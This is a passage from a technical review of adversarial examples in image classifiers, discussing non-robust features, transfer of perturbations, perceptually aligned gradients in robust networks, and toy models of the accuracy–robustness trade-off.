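Here $x_n$ and $y_n$ are the training images and their labels, the weights $\lambda_n$ are positive, and $\langle S,z\rangle$ measures how similar $z$ is to $S$. The sum $S$ blends all the training images, adding one class and subtracting the other. The most efficient perturbation towards a target label $t_n$ is $\varepsilon\, t_n S/\|S\|$, a faint copy of that blend.

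A new network trained on the perturbed images and their target labels then classifies $z$ by the sign of

$$\frac{\sum_n \mu_n t_n\langle x_n,z\rangle}{\sum_n \mu_n}\;+\;\varepsilon\,\frac{\langle S,z\rangle}{\|S\|}$$

where the $\mu_n$ are another set of positive weights. The left-hand term comes from the visible images and their wrong labels. With random labels, its contributions mostly cancel out. The right-hand term comes from the perturbations and never cancels, because every perturbation points towards its own assigned label. For a test image that is weakly similar to all $N$ training images, the perturbation term outgrows the other by a factor of about $\sqrt{N}$, which is 100 for 10,000 images, leaving constants aside. The new network then agrees with the original one.

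Flipped labels, the two-class version of shifted labels, are harder to explain in this way. Every $t_n$ is then the opposite of the true label, so the contributions of the visible images all oppose those of the perturbations and do not cancel out. Kumano and colleagues addressed this case only by adding the assumption that standard networks focus on non-robust features. Their theory therefore explains the random-label result, but it partly assumes what the stricter flipped-label experiment is meant to show.

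*Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024) later extended the main result to wide two-layer networks and any data distribution. The earlier paper explicitly does not consider whether the features in perturbations are robust or non-robust. In its simple network, the pattern that people miss is a blend of ordinary training photographs, too faint and mixed to recognise. Deep networks may use stranger patterns, but their ability to learn from perturbations does not show that they do.

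### Transfer, and adversarial examples that teach nothing

Shah took transfer as a sign that separately trained networks learn the same fragile patterns. Nakkiran measured how often transfer happens. When an ordinary attack on one network aimed for a particular wrong class, a freshly trained network of the same design gave that class 52.1% of the time with an $\ell_\infty$ budget and 82.5% with an $\ell_2$ budget. Accidents of a single training run could not produce that much agreement. But networks of the same design could share a fault, so transfer is better evidence for premise 2 when the designs differ.

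Ilyas and colleagues did find it between different designs, in the result Shah cited that links transfer to learning, but Springer and colleagues found limits to it. Attacks computed on a standard network rarely made networks of other designs output the wrong class the attacker had chosen. Attacks computed on a slightly robust network, trained with a budget of about 1/16, succeeded far more often. In a related test, a standard network classified images rebuilt from another network's features. It got 58.3% right when the other network was also standard, and 79.9% when the other network was slightly robust. The most fragile features therefore seem to vary more from one network to another, so premise 2 fits them less well.

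Nakkiran also showed how to make adversarial examples that hardly transfer. The method trains ten extra networks on the same task and searches for a perturbation that fools the target network while the other ten keep giving the right answer. At each step, the attack moves the image in the direction

$$-\Big(\nabla_x L(f,x,y_{\text{target}})+\operatorname{average}_i\,\nabla_x L(f_i,x,y)\Big)$$

where $f$ is the target network, the $f_i$ are the other ten, and $y$ is the true label. These examples fooled the target network about 99% of the time, but made a new network give the chosen class only 0.8% of the time with an $\ell_\infty$ budget and 1.7% with an $\ell_2$ budget. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with them, the new network was less than 3% accurate on true labels and gave the shifted label more than 70% of the time. The perturbations had taught it nothing about the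 true classes.

Nakkiran concluded that "standard PGD finds features, but bugs are abundant as well". PGD, or projected gradient descent, is the usual attack. Engstrom and colleagues pointed out that these bugs are consistent with the link between transfer and learning, since perturbations that don't fool other networks also don't help them learn.

Crawford and colleagues estimated how common such bugs are in attacks not designed to find them. For each network they attacked, they trained four more with the same design and method, then measured how much each successful perturbation changed the four networks' combined output. They scaled the measure so that 1 is the typical difference between real images of the two classes, and treated scores near 0 as signs of a bug. When each pixel value could change by at most 1/255, 64.3% of the adversarial examples for a standard CIFAR-10 network scored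 below 0.1. The share fell to 39.6% at a limit of 3/255 and to 0.2% at 8/255. Bugs are therefore common among the smallest successful perturbations, but perturbations at the 8/255 limit almost always change something the other networks also respond to.

The measure would count a fault shared by all five networks as a feature of the data. Two checks make this less worrying. New networks learned almost nothing from perturbations chosen to have little effect on the other networks, as in Nakkiran's experiment. Small random crops, rotations and colour changes also made the attacked network return to the right answer in about 86% of these cases, whereas ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95% of the time.

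Crawford and colleagues also tried to repair the bugs with sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that keeps the loss low even when the network's parameters change slightly. At a budget of 3/255, it reduced the share of adversarial examples scoring below 0.1 from 39.6% to 16.2%. But the average $\ell_2$ change needed to alter the network's predictive features stayed at 0.38, compared with 1.61 for an adversarially trained network. This supports the claim by Engstrom and colleagues that removing bugs would leave the fragile features in place.

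### Learners that do not train on labels

So far, every network in these experiments learned from labelled images. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether the fragile patterns are useful to networks that learn in other ways. They tried three:

- **Contrastive learning** trains a network to represent two altered copies of the same image similarly.
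- **Masked image modelling** trains it to fill in hidden parts of an image.
- **Diffusion models** learn to remove noise that researchers have added to an image.

Li and colleagues used the method of Ilyas and colleagues to build robust and non-robust training sets from supervised networks, which are trained on labels. They trained each kind of learner on these sets, then added a simple linear classifier to measure how well the learned representation separated the classes. They divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy reached when the same kind of learner was trained on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio for any learner was 0.791 with the robust set and 0.307 with the non-robust set, whereas the two sets had been almost equally useful in the original supervised experiment. Adversarial examples transferred well between supervised networks of different designs but poorly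 between different kinds of learner, even those with the same underlying design.

Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are "paradigm-wise shortcuts", useful for one way of training and not for others. They compared these features to backdoors, which are meaningless patterns that someone plants in training data so that a network will associate them with a class. But a backdoor predicts the label only because someone planted it, whereas the non-robust features in the relabelling experiment also helped networks classify unaltered photographs.

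The non-robust training set also puts networks trained without labels at a disadvantage. Suppose it contains a picture that looks like a truck, has a faint frog pattern and is labelled "frog". Training with that label rewards a supervised network for detecting the faint pattern. A network trained to fill in missing parts of the picture will do much better by learning what trucks look like, so its failure to learn the frog pattern does not show that real photographs of frogs lack it.

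A further experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that other learners have non-robust features of their own. They extracted these features from each of the three kinds of learner, then measured how accurate every kind became after training on them. Guessing would be about 10% accurate.

| Source of the non-robust features | Supervised learner | Contrastive learner | Masked-image learner | Diffusion learner |
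|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive learner | 18.7% | 60.0% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| Masked-image learner | 12.0% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 15.5% |
| Diffusion learner | 14.1% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 31.1% |

Each set was most useful to the kind of learner it came from, although the margin was tiny for the masked-image learner. The contrastive learner's 60.0% is close to what Ilyas and colleagues found for supervised networks with random labels. Supervised training is therefore probably not the only kind that leads networks to rely on fragile patterns, but which patterns they rely on seems to depend heavily on the training task. The divisions between learners are not absolute, though. An attack designed for contrastive learning reduced accuracy on the classification task only from 78.5% to 70.3%, but a simplified version reduced it to 33.2%.

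Premise 2 is therefore true in a limited sense. Many networks find these patterns, and the patterns predict the labels of new photographs, so they are not faults of one network. But not every system that learned from the same photographs would rely on them.

### Fragile parts of recognisable things

Springer and colleagues proposed that many fragile features respond to small parts of larger, recognisable patterns, such as the texture of a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than to artefacts of the dataset unrelated to anything people would recognise. A tiny perturbation could alter the texture of the nose without affecting the shape of the dog. On its own, the perturbation would look like noise, even though the feature it affects helps the network detect dogs by their noses.

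To test whether fragile features are related to robust ones, researchers trained networks on perturbed images, relabelled so that only the fragile features were useful. They then tested these networks on images rebuilt from a robust network's features. If the fragile features had nothing to do with the robust ones, rebuilding should have removed them, and the networks should have done no better than chance.

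With random labels, the CIFAR-10 network was 21% to 23% accurate on images rebuilt from networks of varying robustness, where chance is 10%. Since robust features might have leaked into its training, Springer and colleagues repeated the test with shifted labels, which should push accuracy below chance unless robust and non-robust features are linked. Accuracy was 11% to 14% on CIFAR-10 and 22% to 24% on the nine ImageNet classes, where chance is about 11%.

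The ImageNet result is reasonably good evidence that some fragile features are tied to recognisable patterns. The CIFAR-10 result is much weaker evidence, since accuracy in the stricter version is only slightly above chance. Neither result shows what share of the fragile features are tied to such patterns. The same network was more accurate on ordinary photographs (21.9% on CIFAR-10 and 38.3% on ImageNet), so some of the features could also be dataset artefacts.

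If Springer and colleagues are right about even some features, premise 1 needs careful wording. People can see a nose or whiskers but may not see the exact detail of them that a network uses. Such a feature is alien only in the weakest sense, and a person who saw the image magnified might well understand why the feature predicts "dog".

The same link could explain why training on the rebuilt robust images protects so little against stronger attacks. Crawford and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network was 61.6% accurate under attacks with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, while an ordinary network trained on the rebuilt images was only 2.0% accurate. Li and colleagues had also found little robustness. They concluded that the vulnerability may not come from the data alone, and suggested that training would also have to address weaknesses in the model.

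Bugs explained few of the successful attacks at that budget. Fewer than 10% scored below 0.1 on Crawford and colleagues' measure, so most altered predictive features. Crawford and colleagues then rebuilt the images again, this time from the features of the network trained on the robust set. The results looked like their starting images, as they do when the source is a standard network. The new network had found fragile features in images that were supposed to contain only robust ones. Their explanation was that robust features contain useful non-robust ones, so a dataset cannot force a network to use the robust version. In their words, features "are defined by how the input is processed".

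Nakkiran had raised a similar problem with the definition used by Ilyas and colleagues. For every robust feature, one can construct a non-robust feature that gives the same value on every real image and differs only on perturbed ones. By that definition every dataset has non-robust features, so we learn nothing about a particular dataset from the fact that it has them. The relabelling experiments are more informative because they show that the perturbations themselves contain information about the classes. But how easily a small change can disrupt a network's use of that information depends on the network as well as the photographs. For example, two networks might both recognise dogs partly by their noses, but only one might mistake a dog for a cat when a few pixels on its nose change.

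## What the gradients of standard and robust networks look like

The relabelling experiments show that perturbations carry information about the classes, but a person who looks at a magnified perturbation usually sees only speckle. Displaying a network's gradient as a picture is another way to find out what the network responds to. These pictures tend to look like noise for standard networks, while for robust networks they often show parts of the object in the photograph. Many researchers take this difference as a sign that robust networks use features closer to the ones people use.

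### Making a gradient image

The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels has one entry for each pixel value, so it can be displayed as an image the same size as the input. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, did this for networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet. For the handwritten digits, they coloured positive entries blue and negative entries red. For photographs, they clipped entries more than three standard deviations from the mean and rescaled the result to the normal brightness range. They did not process the images further.

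A strong spot in a gradient image marks a pixel where a small change would alter the loss a lot. If the strong spots trace a bird's beak and wing, it is natural to conclude that the network recognises birds by those parts. Tsipras and colleagues found that the gradients of robust networks followed edges and other features that people notice, whereas those of standard networks had no coherent pattern. They called these experiments "only exploratory".

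Judging how noisy standard gradients are is partly subjective. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) describe the gradients of standard networks as "highly structured and explanatory" and try to explain why. They mainly discuss gradients of class scores rather than of the loss, which may account for some of the disagreement. In most of this work, the researchers looked at the gradient images and decided for themselves what they resembled. The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) points out that a proper test of "human alignment" would need human subjects and a rigorous definition.

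### Following the gradient

Researchers can also follow the gradient over many steps, as in projected gradient descent, and look at the resulting image. Tsipras and colleagues did this, allowing much larger changes to the image than the robust networks had been trained on. The images made with a standard network looked like grainy versions of the original photographs, even though the network now assigned them to another class. Those made with a robust network often looked like members of the other class.

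Perceptually aligned gradients are input gradients that look to people like meaningful changes to the image rather than noise. Researchers use the term both for single gradient images and for the images produced by following gradients over many steps.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used the effect to generate pictures. To make an image of class $y$, they drew a blurry random starting image $x_0$ and searched nearby for the image with the lowest loss for that class:

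$$x=\underset{\|x'-x_0\|_2\le\varepsilon}{\arg\min}\;L(x',y),\qquad x_0\sim\mathcal{N}(\mu_y,\Sigma_y)$$

Here $\mu_y$ and $\Sigma_y$ are the mean and covariance of pixel values in real images of the class. The method is an ordinary targeted attack with a large budget. It produced recognisable animals and objects from many ImageNet classes, using a single robust network not trained to generate images. The starting image already has some of the class's typical colours and layout, but the method also turned horses into zebras and hand-drawn sketches into realistic-looking animals.

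Two common measures of image quality gave conflicting results for the robust network's images. The Inception Score is high when a separate classifier labels the generated images confidently and they cover many classes. On ImageNet, the robust network scored 259.0, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN, then a leading image generator. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. BigGAN did far better on it, scoring 7.4 to the robust network's 36.0. Santurkar and colleagues suggested that their Inception Score was likely high because their images are in effect adversarial examples, which can transfer to the scoring classifier and make it confident too. Images that look right to people may therefore also contain patterns that only networks respond to.

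### Matching two images inside a network

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) compared networks by finding different images that each one represents almost identically. They adjusted one photograph, the source, until the network's activations nearly matched those for another, the target. Ilyas and colleagues used the same method to rebuild their training images.

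With a standard network, the adjusted image again usually looked like the source, so a picture of a dog could have almost the same internal representation as a picture of a crab. With a robust network, the adjusted image resembled the target, even when the target was a structured random pattern or came from a class absent from the training data. The robust network's activations could come close to the target's only after the image had changed by far more than adversarial training allows, so the effect extends well beyond the small changes covered in training.

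Engstrom and colleagues also searched for images that strongly activate a single unit in that layer. In robust networks, searches on the same unit tended to produce the same recognisable feature, such as stripes, whatever the starting image. In standard networks, the results mostly looked meaningless. Other researchers had produced attractive pictures from standard networks by adding rules that favour natural-looking images, but it is hard to tell how much of such a picture comes from the network and how much from the rules. Engstrom and colleagues thought their results supported the view that standard networks use features "vastly different from what humans use, or even recognize".

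Later work makes these results look less clear-cut. *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues, 2023) showed that the outcome depends on how one searches for the matching image. The study started each search from random pixels and used an automatic measure of perceptual similarity to check how often the finished image was closer to the target than to the starting point. For a robust ResNet-50, a common network design, the figure on ImageNet was 51% with a plain search but 14% with a search that favoured images that look unlike the target. A standard ResNet-50 scored 0% with the plain search and 16% with a search that favoured natural-looking images. The search for unlike images was optimised against the same kind of measure that later scored its results, so the 14% may partly reflect errors in the measure. Even so, robust networks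 evidently also treat some very different-looking images as the same.

Nanda and colleagues also found that robustness does not guarantee alignment. On CIFAR-10, two adversarially trained networks of different designs were 53% and 48% accurate under attack. With the plain search, the first scored 83% for alignment and the second 0.25%. Human judges gave the second network a higher score than the plain search did, but still rated it far below the first. Network design therefore matters too, and adversarial training alone does not explain the resemblance that Engstrom and colleagues saw.

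A reconstruction may also fail because of the method used. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion* (2021) reconstructs images from a network's class scores with a separately trained generator, and attributes earlier failures to weak reconstruction methods rather than lost visual information. A standard network's scores can thus contain plenty of information about what a person would see in the photograph, but the matching experiment shows that other, less visible changes can imitate that information.

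### Aligned gradients without adversarial training

Aligned gradients might have been a quirk of adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, looked for them in networks made robust by randomized smoothing, which averages a network's output over many noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat f_\sigma(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+\eta)\big]$$

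Here $f$ is the original network and $\eta$ is random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Nearby images share most of their noisy copies, so a small change to an image cannot shift the average very far. Kaur and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained on noisy ImageNet photographs and estimated each gradient from 20 noisy copies. They then changed photographs towards a chosen class, moving each one an $\ell_2$ distance of at most 40. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, that limit is about a tenth of the brightness range per pixel value.

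The photographs took on visible features of the chosen class, as they did with an adversarially trained network. More noise gave more coherent results. The method tended to produce one instance of the class with a large $\sigma$ and to scatter parts of the class around the picture with a small one. Images generated from scratch often lacked overall coherence. For example, one solar dish was made up of several overlapping dishes. These networks respond to recognisable parts, but the pictures are weaker evidence that the networks represent how the parts fit together.

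Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the reverse direction. They trained networks to have aligned gradients, without showing them any perturbed images, and checked whether this made them robust. Their loss adds a penalty to the usual one:

$$L_{\text{total}}=L\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda\sum_{t=1}^{C}\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_x f_t(x),\,v_t(x)\big)\Big)$$

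The sum runs over all $C$ classes. The network's score for class $t$ is $f_t$, and $v_t(x)$ is the direction in which the image should change to look more like that class. The penalty is zero when the gradient points exactly in that direction, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight.

Nobody knows the correct directions, so Ganz and colleagues tried several substitutes. The simplest ones point from the current photograph towards a single arbitrary photograph from the class, the average of the class, or the most similar photograph in it. A more principled version uses a diffusion model to estimate which changes would make the image more typical of the class, and subtracts the changes that would make it more typical of images in general. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under a standard set of strong attacks.

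| Training | Ordinary photographs | Attack, $\ell_2$ budget 0.5 | Attack, $\ell_\infty$ budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradients towards one photograph per class | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Gradients towards the class average | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| Gradients towards the most similar photograph | 80.7% | 42.1% | 7.5% |
| Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
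| Adversarial training with the $\ell_2$ norm | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |

Aligning the gradients gave the network most of the $\ell_2$ robustness of adversarial training, but reduced ordinary accuracy more. On a small dataset and with a vision transformer, another type of network, gradient alignment did better than adversarial training. The transformer was 61.0% accurate under $\ell_2$ attack, compared with 43.0% with adversarial training. Increasing $\lambda$ also made the gradients look more meaningful and the networks more robust.

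This is good evidence that the two properties are linked, but not that human-like perception produces the robustness. Pointing every "frog" gradient towards one arbitrary photograph of a frog uses very little of what people know about frogs, yet it accounts for most of the gain. The benefit may come largely from making the gradients consistent from one image to the next. Training towards equally consistent directions that mean nothing to people would help distinguish the two explanations.

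### Alignment peaks at moderate robustness

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, found that making networks more robust brings their gradients closer to human perception only up to a point. They trained networks to many levels of robustness, using adversarial training, smoothing and a direct penalty on large gradients. They measured alignment by comparing each network's gradients with the changes that a diffusion model suggests to make an image more typical of its class. On CIFAR-10 and small ImageNet images, alignment rose with robustness, peaked at a moderate level and then declined, which one might not expect if adversarial training simply moved networks towards human perception. Accuracy on ordinary photographs also fell steeply in the most robust networks.

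Their explanation starts from the idea that natural images lie on a manifold, a thin, curved surface within the space of all possible pixel values. A change that stays on the surface turns a photograph into another plausible one, such as the same dog with its head turned, while a change that leaves the surface produces an image no camera would record.

For very small changes, there is an exact relation between a network's robustness to the second kind of change and the direction of its gradient. A small random change $u$ alters the network's output by about $\nabla f\cdot u$. If $u$ is equally likely to point in any direction, the average squared change in the output is proportional to $\|\nabla f\|^2$. If we keep only the part of $u$ that leaves the surface, it is proportional to $\|\nabla f_{\text{off}}\|^2$, where $\nabla f_{\text{off}}$ is the part of the gradient that leaves the surface.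 Therefore

$$\frac{\text{average squared response to the part of } u \text{ off the surface}}{\text{average squared response to all of } u}=\frac{\|\nabla f_{\text{off}}\|^2}{\|\nabla f\|^2}$$

If a network hardly responds to changes that move an image off the surface, its gradients must lie almost along the surface. Following such a gradient leads, at least at first, to other plausible images.

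The equation holds for any network, so the explanation depends on why robust training first reduces the response to off-surface changes. Srinivas and colleagues argue that a network must respond to some changes along the surface to tell the classes apart, but can ignore changes off it without losing accuracy on real photographs. Their measurements fit this account. Moderate robust training reduced the response to off-surface changes and left the response to changes along the surface about the same. Stronger training reduced both, and the networks became less accurate. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that robust training must work this way, and their measure of alignment uses a diffusion model as a stand-in for the ideal classifier.

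On this account, some of the noise in standard gradients may reflect how the network responds to images unlike anything a camera produces, because training did not constrain its behavior on such images. That noise would come from a gap in training rather than from a foreign pattern the network found in photographs. The relabelling experiments show that this cannot explain all of the noise, since perturbations also contain information that helps with real photographs. A gradient image does not show which parts of the noise come from the training gap and which from useful patterns.

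Recent work mostly treats aligned gradients as an established tool. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses adversarially trained networks to find realistic changes to an image that would alter a classifier's answer. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) uses gradients from a robust classifier to steer an image generator towards a chosen class. Both uses depend on the gradients making visual sense, but neither requires the robust network to have the same concepts as people.

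### What a gradient can show about a category

Santurkar said in the 2020 tutorial that robust models can help to bridge the gap between the features that networks use and those that people use. On a simple reading of the contrast in gradients, standard networks respond to something foreign, and adversarial training pulls them towards human categories. That reading depends on premise 3, which is the step from features to categories.

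A gradient describes how a network's output changes around one image, while a category covers every image the network would place in the class. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) defines a network's version of a class concept as the set of all possible images it assigns to the class with high confidence, usually above 90%. Two networks can have nearly the same set and very different gradients. Suppose a classifier labels an image "cat" whenever the cat score exceeds the dog score, and someone adds $0.001\sin(10{,}000\,x_1)$ to the cat score, where $x_1$ is the brightness of one pixel. The added term changes the score by at most 0.001, so it affects the label only when the two scores are almost tied. But its slope can be as large as 10, enough to dominate the gradient image if the other slopes are around 1.

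Small steps along the gradients of standard networks change confident answers, so these networks have more than harmless ripples. The example shows only that a noisy gradient image is not enough to establish this, and that one has to take the steps and check whether the network's answers change.

Gradients of class scores have a further problem, which Srinivas and Fleuret set out. A classifier first computes a score $f_i(x)$ for each class, then converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

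$$p_i(x)=\frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Now add the same function $g(x)$ to every score. The new probabilities are

$$\tilde p_i(x)=\frac{e^{f_i(x)+g(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)+g(x)}}=\frac{e^{g(x)}\,e^{f_i(x)}}{e^{g(x)}\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}=p_i(x)$$

Scores of 3 for "cat" and 1 for "dog" give an 88% probability of "cat", and so do scores of 13 and 11. But the gradient of each score has changed:

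$$\nabla_x\tilde f_i(x)=\nabla_x f_i(x)+\nabla_x g(x)$$

Since $g$ can be any differentiable function, we can make the score gradients look like almost anything. Let $h$ be a picture of a panda, written as a list of pixel values, and let $g(x)=k\,\langle h,x\rangle$ for some large number $k$. The gradient of $g$ is $k$ times the panda. The gradient of every class score, including those for "truck" and "frog", now looks like a panda, yet the network gives the same probabilities as before for every image.

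Adding $g$ changes only the gradients of individual scores. The probabilities stay the same, so their gradients and the gradient of the usual loss, $-\log p_y(x)$, do too. The difference between two scores, which determines where the network switches from one class to another, is also unchanged because $g$ cancels out. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) uses such differences to calculate how far an image is from a decision boundary. Adding $g$ therefore does not change the network's robustness.

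This is also a practical problem. Heatmaps computed from a network's scores are supposed to show the important parts of an image, but *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates a small alteration to a network that radically changes them while its outputs stay the same. Ordinary training does nothing to prevent such shifts in the scores. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion* notes that the softmax function removes them before they can affect the loss.

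Adversarial training does not prevent them either. Adding $g$ changes neither the attacks that follow the loss nor the adversarial training loss, so the score gradients of a robust network can vary as freely as those of a standard one. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* describes the gradients of robust classifiers as resistant to arbitrary manipulation, because the attacks used in training depend on those gradients, but this is at best true of loss gradients.

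The main contrast holds despite this objection. Tsipras and colleagues displayed gradients of the loss, and Santurkar and colleagues generated images by lowering the loss, so adding $g$ would not have changed their pictures. The objection applies more to Kaur and colleagues, who followed the scores because they found that this gave more convincing images than following the loss. Ganz and colleagues also trained on score gradients, but they measured accuracy under attack too, which a shared function cannot improve. Their training must therefore have changed how the networks distinguish the classes.

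Rearranging the softmax formula suggests why following the scores might give better pictures:

$$f_i(x)=\log p_i(x)+\log\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}$$

The last term is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect which class the network chooses. Srinivas and Fleuret interpret it as part of an implicit model of what images in the dataset look like. If so, changing an image to raise a class's score can make it look more natural as well as more like that class. The two researchers found that training a network to improve this implicit model made its score gradients clearer, and that training it to do the opposite made them worse. A clear gradient may therefore show what the network has learned about images in general rather than how it distinguishes cats from dogs.

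Even a reliable gradient is not enough to determine what category a network has learned. A feature can be part of something familiar and still look like noise in a gradient image, as in Springer and colleagues' example of the fine texture of a dog's nose. Recognisable gradients can also come from a network that sorts images by the wrong features. A robust network that Santurkar and colleagues trained to tell horses from zebras relied on the background instead of the animals.

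The robust network that generated the recognisable ImageNet pictures classified only 45% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Nanda and colleagues tested a standard ResNet-50 that was 76% accurate and a robust version that was 63% accurate. If having the same concept means sorting ordinary photographs as people do, the standard network is closer to us, despite its noisy gradients. The robust networks are closer only if the comparison also includes photographs altered to mislead the networks.

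## The geometry of fragile features and of learned classes

A network with an alien concept of "cat" could classify ordinary photographs well and still fail when an image is changed slightly. The same could happen to a network with an ordinary concept if the mathematics of the task makes accurate classifiers fragile. To distinguish these explanations, researchers have built several artificial problems in which they know exactly what the classes are and can trace where the fragility comes from.

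### Many weak cues

Tsipras and colleagues devised a problem with two labels, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, in which every input has one strong cue and many weak ones. The strong cue $x_1$ equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite the other 5%. Each of the $d$ weak cues follows a normal distribution that leans slightly towards the label:

$$x_i\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1),\qquad i=2,\dots,d+1$$

With $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$, the sign of one weak cue matches the label only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 cues reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.01 but leaves the mean at $0.03y$, which is now three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. The sign of the average therefore matches the label 99.9% of the time, more often than the strong cue does.

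Now suppose an attacker can change each number by up to 0.06. Subtracting $0.06y$ from every weak cue moves the mean of their average to $-0.03y$, and accuracy falls to about 0.1%, even though each cue changes by only 6% of its standard deviation. A change of 0.06 can't flip the sign of the strong cue, which would have to move by more than 1.

No cleverer classifier escapes this. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with ordinary accuracy $1-\delta$ has an accuracy under this attack of at most

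$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

where $p$ is the reliability of the strong cue. With $p=0.95$ the limit is $19\delta$, so a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs can be at most 19% accurate under attack. More data would not help, because the most accurate classifier is itself fragile. The model also reproduces transfer, since one shift fools every classifier that relies on the weak cues.

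Fragility thus requires only many cues that each point slightly toward the correct class, and none of them has to be strange. An opinion poll has the same weakness, since small shifts in each of 10,000 answers can reverse a forecast that no single answer would affect. People could not see a lean of 0.03 in one cue, but they can understand the whole pattern from a one-sentence explanation.

Tsipras and colleagues found something similar with real digits when they trained linear classifiers to tell 5s from 7s. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, while the robust one ignored them. Standard training on only the better-correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier.

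Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, objected that the attack in this model does not produce proper adversarial examples. With the numbers above, the weak cues after the attack typically favour the wrong label by odds of $e^{18}$, about 66 million to one, while the strong cue favours the right label by only 19 to one. An ideal observer who knew how the data arise would therefore choose the wrong label too, whereas people still see a panda in a perturbed image of one. The model explains how an accurate classifier can be fragile, but it has no counterpart to the human viewer whose judgement stays the same.

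The proven conflict between accuracy and robustness may not hold for photographs. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) reports that images of different classes in standard test sets are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust, and concludes that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. Weak cues can still matter, however. Ilyas and colleagues describe a distribution on which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training finds an accurate, fragile one.

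### Directions in which images vary little

Goh looked for useful, fragile features in real photographs of trucks and frogs from CIFAR-10, using only weighted sums of pixels. Let $a$ be a list of weights with length 1, and let $\sigma_a$ be the standard deviation of the weighted sum across the dataset. For an $\ell_2$ budget of $\varepsilon$, the usefulness that remains under attack is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y f(x)\big]-\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma_a},\qquad f(x)=\frac{a^{\top}x}{\sigma_a}$$

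The penalty is large when $\sigma_a$ is small, because along a direction in which photographs hardly differ, even a slight change is large compared with the natural variation.

Goh split the dataset of photographs into directions of variation, from broad patterns of light and dark to fine detail. The fine-detail directions were less robust but also less useful, and no single direction was both useful and fragile. As in the weak-cue model, a useful fragile feature appeared only when Goh added up all the directions below a certain robustness, giving each the sign that matched the label.

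Goh's other construction, the mixture that exposed a gap in the definition of non-robust features, contaminates an informative direction with a fragile one. Suppose that a broad direction has a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with the label, while a fine direction has a standard deviation of 0.1 and no correlation with the label. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the broad direction keeps a usefulness of 0.3 under attack. A sum that gives the broad direction a weight of 0.2 and the fine one 0.8 still has a correlation of 0.46 with the label, but its usefulness under attack is $-0.30$. The fine direction makes the sum fragile without adding any information about the label, all of which comes from the broad direction.

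Ilyas and colleagues analysed the effect of narrow directions in the problem of two overlapping clouds of points, where $x\sim\mathcal{N}(y\mu,\Sigma)$. Here $\mu$ is the centre of one cloud, $-\mu$ is the centre of the other, and $\Sigma$ describes their spread. The best classifier is

$$\operatorname{sign}\big(x^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu\big)$$

If the measurements vary independently, the weight on each is $\mu_i/\sigma_i^2$, its mean divided by its variance. A measurement with a tiny variance can therefore get a very large weight.

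Suppose that a broad measurement has mean $\pm1$ and standard deviation 1, and a fine one has mean $\pm0.1$ and standard deviation 0.05. The classifier's weights are 1 and 40. At the centre of the positive class, the score is $1\times1+40\times0.1=5$. A change of 0.2 in the broad measurement alters the score by 0.2, but the same change in the fine one alters it by 8, enough to flip the answer. People and attackers measure the size of a change by ordinary distance, whereas the classifier's response depends in effect on the size of the change relative to the spread of the data. Ilyas and colleagues trace the vulnerability to this mismatch.

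They also calculated how much extra loss an attacker can cause when large perturbations carry a cost $C$ per unit of distance. Each direction contributes

$$\Big(\frac{C\sigma_i^2}{C\sigma_i^2-1}\Big)^2-1$$

With $C=500$, the fine direction in the example contributes 24 and the broad one 0.004. For a fixed total variance, the sum is smallest when the data vary equally in every direction.

Adversarial training replaces the true spread $\Sigma$ with a wider one:

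$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac12\Sigma+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma+\tfrac14\Sigma^2}$$

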